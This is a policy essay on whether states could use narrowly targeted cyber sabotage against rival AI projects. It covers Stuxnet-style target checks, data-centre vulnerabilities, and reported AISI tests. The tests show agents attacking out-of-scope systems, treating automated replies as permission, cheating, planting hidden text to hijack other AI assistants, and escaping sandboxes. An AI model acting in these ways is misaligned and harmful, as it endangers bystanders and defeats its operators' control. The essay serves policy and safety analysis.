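Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for an international AI moratorium that participating countries would enforce by air strike if necessary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says such enforcement assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and enough capability for sabotage. Wildeford doubts that the scheme would succeed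 in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn it into deterrence. This fairly answers the worry that the idea would invite sabotage, but it does little to address the objections that sabotage would fail or that nobody could tell when to carry it out.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The milder options, including cyber tools, therefore exist only while data centres are fairly easy to break into. But every AI company has good reasons to keep out intruders, including criminals who want to steal its models, and it would be strange to ask a company to stay vulnerable for the sake of stability.

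Newer work considers attacks from the defender's perspective. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, calls for an American strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The United States would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if someone stole a model or attacked AI infrastructure. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that data centres which train or run military AI could plausibly become targets, much as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. It also predicts that some operations will target civilian industries, because the same AI agents can serve both military and civilian purposes.

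### What a check could recognise

No state is publicly known to have built a cyber tool that could stop a rival's largest AI project and nothing else, so the best guide to how one might recognise its target is how older tools recognised theirs.

A tool modelled on Stuxnet would target the PLCs that run a data centre's pumps, fans and electrical switches. Hospitals and offices use similar equipment, and none of it is as unusual as a motor that needs power at 1,064 Hz, so a target check would have to use local details, such as the labels engineers give each pump. Even these may not identify one building, because a company that builds ten data centres from one design may use the same labels in all of them.

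Cluster software divides a job among thousands of chips and restarts the parts that fail. It is a better clue to a building's purpose than a pump is, although universities and weather services run some of the same programs.

The narrowest check would look for a single training run, the months-long computation that produces a model. The nearest precedent is fast16, which altered only one kind of simulation. A check for one run could in principle leave every other job on the same machines unaffected. But the attackers would need detailed, current knowledge of the run, and a state with that much access might prefer to keep spying on it rather than sabotage it.

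| | Cascade at Natanz | Power and cooling | Cluster software | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How distinctive is it? | Very: 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | Not very, apart from local labels | Fairly | Very, if the attackers know its settings |
| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over years | Over weeks | The run ends within months |
| Do unrelated customers share it? | No | Often | Often | Rarely |
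| Can the work move elsewhere? | Only to other centrifuges | Yes, if there are spare chips | Yes, if there are spare chips | Yes, from the last saved copy |

The cascade suited a built-in check unusually well on all four points. The power and cooling controllers come closest to it in how slowly they change, but a mistake there would also hurt the most bystanders. If the building belongs to a cloud company, the AI project may be one customer among hundreds who would all lose cooling together, and a check that confirms the weapon is in the right building would not protect the others.

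None of these checks can detect whether a project is threatening. A program can count the chips working on one job, but a very large job might produce a video generator, while a smaller one might produce the system that the attackers fear. Someone has to judge from intelligence which project is a threat before the tool acts, just as someone has to decide which fuel depot is a military objective.

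### When the work can move

Iran could enrich uranium only where it had working centrifuges, so breaking them stopped the work until it installed more. Training an AI model is different because developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model and can resume from it on other machines.

For illustration, a training run might be due to last 90 days, with a copy of the model saved every hour. If an attack shuts down the building on day 75, the developers lose at most an hour of training, plus the time they need to find other chips. If an attack instead quietly corrupts the calculations from day 30 and the developers notice on day 75, they have to go back to the last good copy and lose 45 days of training, or all 75 if they have deleted the old copies.

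A hidden attack on the calculations could therefore delay the rival much more than a shutdown would, but it's of little use as a warning because the rival doesn't know about it. A shutdown is a clear warning, but it may cause very little delay if the rival has spare machines. The delay could be much longer if the rival has no spares and the attack damages equipment that takes months to replace.

### Keeping the check up to date

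The developers of fast16 wrote patterns for up to ten builds of two simulation programs, probably because the engineers kept changing versions. Cluster software may change much faster than these commercial packages. If a data centre installs a new version every two weeks, patterns for ten builds would cover 20 weeks.

Each time the target updates its software, the attackers have to get a copy of the new version, adjust the weapon's targeting check, test it and deliver the change. A state planning a single attack has to keep this up only until then, but one that wants a standing threat has to do it for as long as the standoff lasts. Nuclear weapons also need maintenance, but an opponent can't make them obsolete by installing a software update. Each update to the cyber weapon also gives defenders another chance to notice it, and if the data centre has an air gap, the updates may not arrive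 at all.

The developers could write a looser check that keeps working through more updates, but fast16's patterns already matched two unrelated programs by accident. The work of maintaining a strict check therefore pushes developers towards checks that are more likely to pass on the wrong system. They could avoid the problem by targeting the power and cooling controllers, which change slowly, but that would again put other customers at risk.

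### Compared with a missile or a worm

The case for constrained sabotage is fairly strong if a state has already decided to stop a rival's project. A missile would probably kill people at the site, and the rival's government could hardly ignore it. A worm with no target check could spread far beyond the site, as NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine, and might well infect the attacker's own companies. A tool that stops one hall of machines for a week would probably kill nobody, and the attackers could deny it or offer to end it. An expiry date would also disable the tool if the dispute was settled and everybody forgot about it.

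Another argument for limited cyber tools concerns escalation. A government that has only missiles has to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. A limited cyber tool lets it first show that it is serious. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the same instability from the opposite perspective.

However, leaders are more willing to use a safer weapon, much as they were more willing to station locked warheads near the front line. A president who would never bomb a data centre might approve a limited intrusion, and then several more. Each would do less harm than an air strike, but the total risk could still rise.

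The comparison also depends on the tool working as designed. Even Stuxnet may have missed part of its target. A government that discovers during a crisis that its limited option has failed may be closer to using missiles than if it had never relied on it.

### What the victim finds

Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a state that wants to act against a rival at short notice has to plant its tool in advance. The rival may then find the tool on its machines.

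Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains why this is dangerous. States break into each other's networks partly for defensive reasons, such as learning what an opponent is planning. The victim can't reliably distinguish such a break-in from preparation for an attack, so it's safer to assume the worst. It may respond by breaking into the intruder's networks, which looks just as threatening if the intruder notices.

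Built-in limits do little to reassure the victim. Imagine that engineers find a dormant program on a controller in a data centre's power supply:

- If they can read the target check, they learn that this copy would act only here. They don't learn whether there are other copies in the national grid.
- If the developers encrypted the payload with a key from the target, as in Gauss, the engineers may not be able to tell a week's outage from permanent damage.
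- An expiry date shows that the threat may be temporary, but the operators may be able to extend it with an update.
- An activation key shows that someone elsewhere will decide when the tool acts, which is hardly comforting.

Data centres get electricity from the same networks as homes and hospitals, so a tool planted at the local power company would look like preparation for a blackout, even if its targeting check let it act only on the line that feeds one data centre.

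*AI Security Priorities* recommends a detailed, mostly classified policy for American officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public one. The vagueness may deter a cautious attacker, but it also leaves open whether a dormant tool counts as an attack. A government that has promised consequences may feel it has to respond to such a tool.

To reassure its rival, the attacking state could write down the tool's limits in advance and publish only a hash of the document. If the rival found the tool, the state could hand over the document, and the rival could check it against the hash to confirm that the limits were not made up afterwards. But the state would then be admitting that the tool was its own, and the document would not prove that there were no other tools.

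The danger is easy to exaggerate, since states often respond to an intrusion by removing it and complaining, and Iran did not go to war when it learned about Stuxnet. Discovery would be much more dangerous if the victim's leaders believed the next few weeks would decide who controlled superintelligence, which is the situation MAIM is meant to deal with.

### Faster analysis of captured tools

AI shortens the time a victim needs to understand malware it has found, as it did for SentinelOne's analysts with fast16. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code). According to Digital Today, the model solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert might need about 12 hours.

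Companies that sell AI models can't easily keep this help from anyone. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face ran into the safety restrictions of American models when it tried to analyse the attack. It instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that GLM 5.2 and another recent open-weight model were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

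Faster analysis should make governments somewhat less likely to misread a tool. A government in a crisis can't wait years, as the analysts of fast16 did, to find out whether a tool threatens one building or a whole grid. Faster analysis also helps people who want to reuse the exploit.

AI models also give developers who worry about reuse more reason to encrypt the payload. A model can quickly read an unencrypted target check, but without the key it can't read an encrypted one any more than a human analyst can, although it can suggest more guesses. Encryption will also make it harder for the victim to see that the tool was limited.

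### Cheaper break-ins

AISI also tests whether AI agents can do the breaking in. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using programs and checking the results as it goes. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The company does sensitive commercial research, and the agents had to gain administrative control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results:

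| Model | Result | Median time (hours) | Median cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 | 168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 | 429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every run | – | – |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A mistake in the router settings also let an agent reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

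The result is not direct evidence about data centres, and AISI's partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But a state used to need a team of specialists for work like this. If gaining access becomes easy, many more states could threaten an AI project. Building a good target check will also be a larger share of the total work, and a state in a hurry may decide to leave it out.

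An AI agent may not need a target check written in advance, because it can explore a network and decide which systems to attack, as the human intruders did at Sony Pictures. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) treats such autonomous weapons as a potential catastrophe. The danger depends largely on whether an agent attacks only what its operators told it to attack.

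### Astra and its instructions

On 28 September 2026 AISI published a test of whether AI models attack only the systems they are allowed to during a security task. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted systems in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Supply-chain attacks reach a target by corrupting software the target uses.

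The tests ran in a simulation, so Astra attacked no real systems. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model had first received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to look for another route. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

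AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI says that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be true, because AISI tested one kind of situation and OpenAI was describing an average over many. A weapon's behaviour in the situation where it is used matters more than its average behaviour, so a model that follows most rules but sometimes attacks bystanders when its task is difficult would be a poor choice against a well-defended data centre.

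Even a fairly low rate adds up when operators run many agents. If each run independently breaks its limits with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 29.2%, ten runs give a chance of about 97%. At 6.3%, they give about 48%. (The rates come from one test, so this only illustrates how quickly the risk grows.)

AI systems other than Astra have also gone out of scope. AISI had reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

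On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of them ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that this agent reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting there were part of the test.

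### Why an instruction is weaker than a coded check

Stuxnet's target check compared numbers, which left no room for interpretation. If a plant had 32 of the right frequency converters instead of 33, the payload did not run, however useful an attack there might have been. An AI agent, by contrast, has to interpret its instructions while trying to complete a task. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some of its attacks by claiming that they were not dangerous or not forbidden.

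Other people can also change an agent's instructions. The Mythos 5 agent in the July incident planted hidden text meant to take control of other AI assistants that might read its code. Defenders could leave similar text on their own network to make an intruding agent stop, but someone who wanted to start a conflict could use it to make the agent attack a third country.

An instruction is also much harder to test than a coded check. A reviewer can read a coded check and work out which configurations will pass, but can only test an agent by running it many times and counting the failures. If the agent never breaks its limits in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs are weak evidence if the agent behaves differently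 when it suspects a test. Anthropic admits that its checks before releasing Mythos 5 gave no warning of misconduct as serious as what later happened.

An agent limited by instructions could notice that a data centre also handles a hospital's records, and stop. No check in Stuxnet or fast16 could do this, and the legal duty to cancel an attack on the wrong target depends on someone or something noticing the mistake. An agent that used its judgement only to hold back would be better than a coded check alone, but the same judgement can lead it to go further than its operators wanted.

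The sensible design lets the agent choose among targets but puts the limits in ordinary code that the agent can't change. A separate program on the operators' computers could pass on only commands addressed to approved systems. For anything destructive, it could require a human official's signature as an activation key. Astra sometimes took a vague automatic reply as permission, but such a reply would fail a signature check.

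This is harder than putting a target check in a worm, because an agent can look for ways around its constraints. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal tests. AISI warns that sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents, may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. Blocking one connection is also not enough if the agent can open another. In the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol used public services to connect its own attack infrastructure, and a Mythos 5 agent published its account password so that other agents could use it.

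Behind an air gap, the agent and the program that limits it would both have to run on the victim's computers, which might not have room for them. The operators could not monitor either one, and an agent that had taken over the network might also be able to take over the program that limits it.
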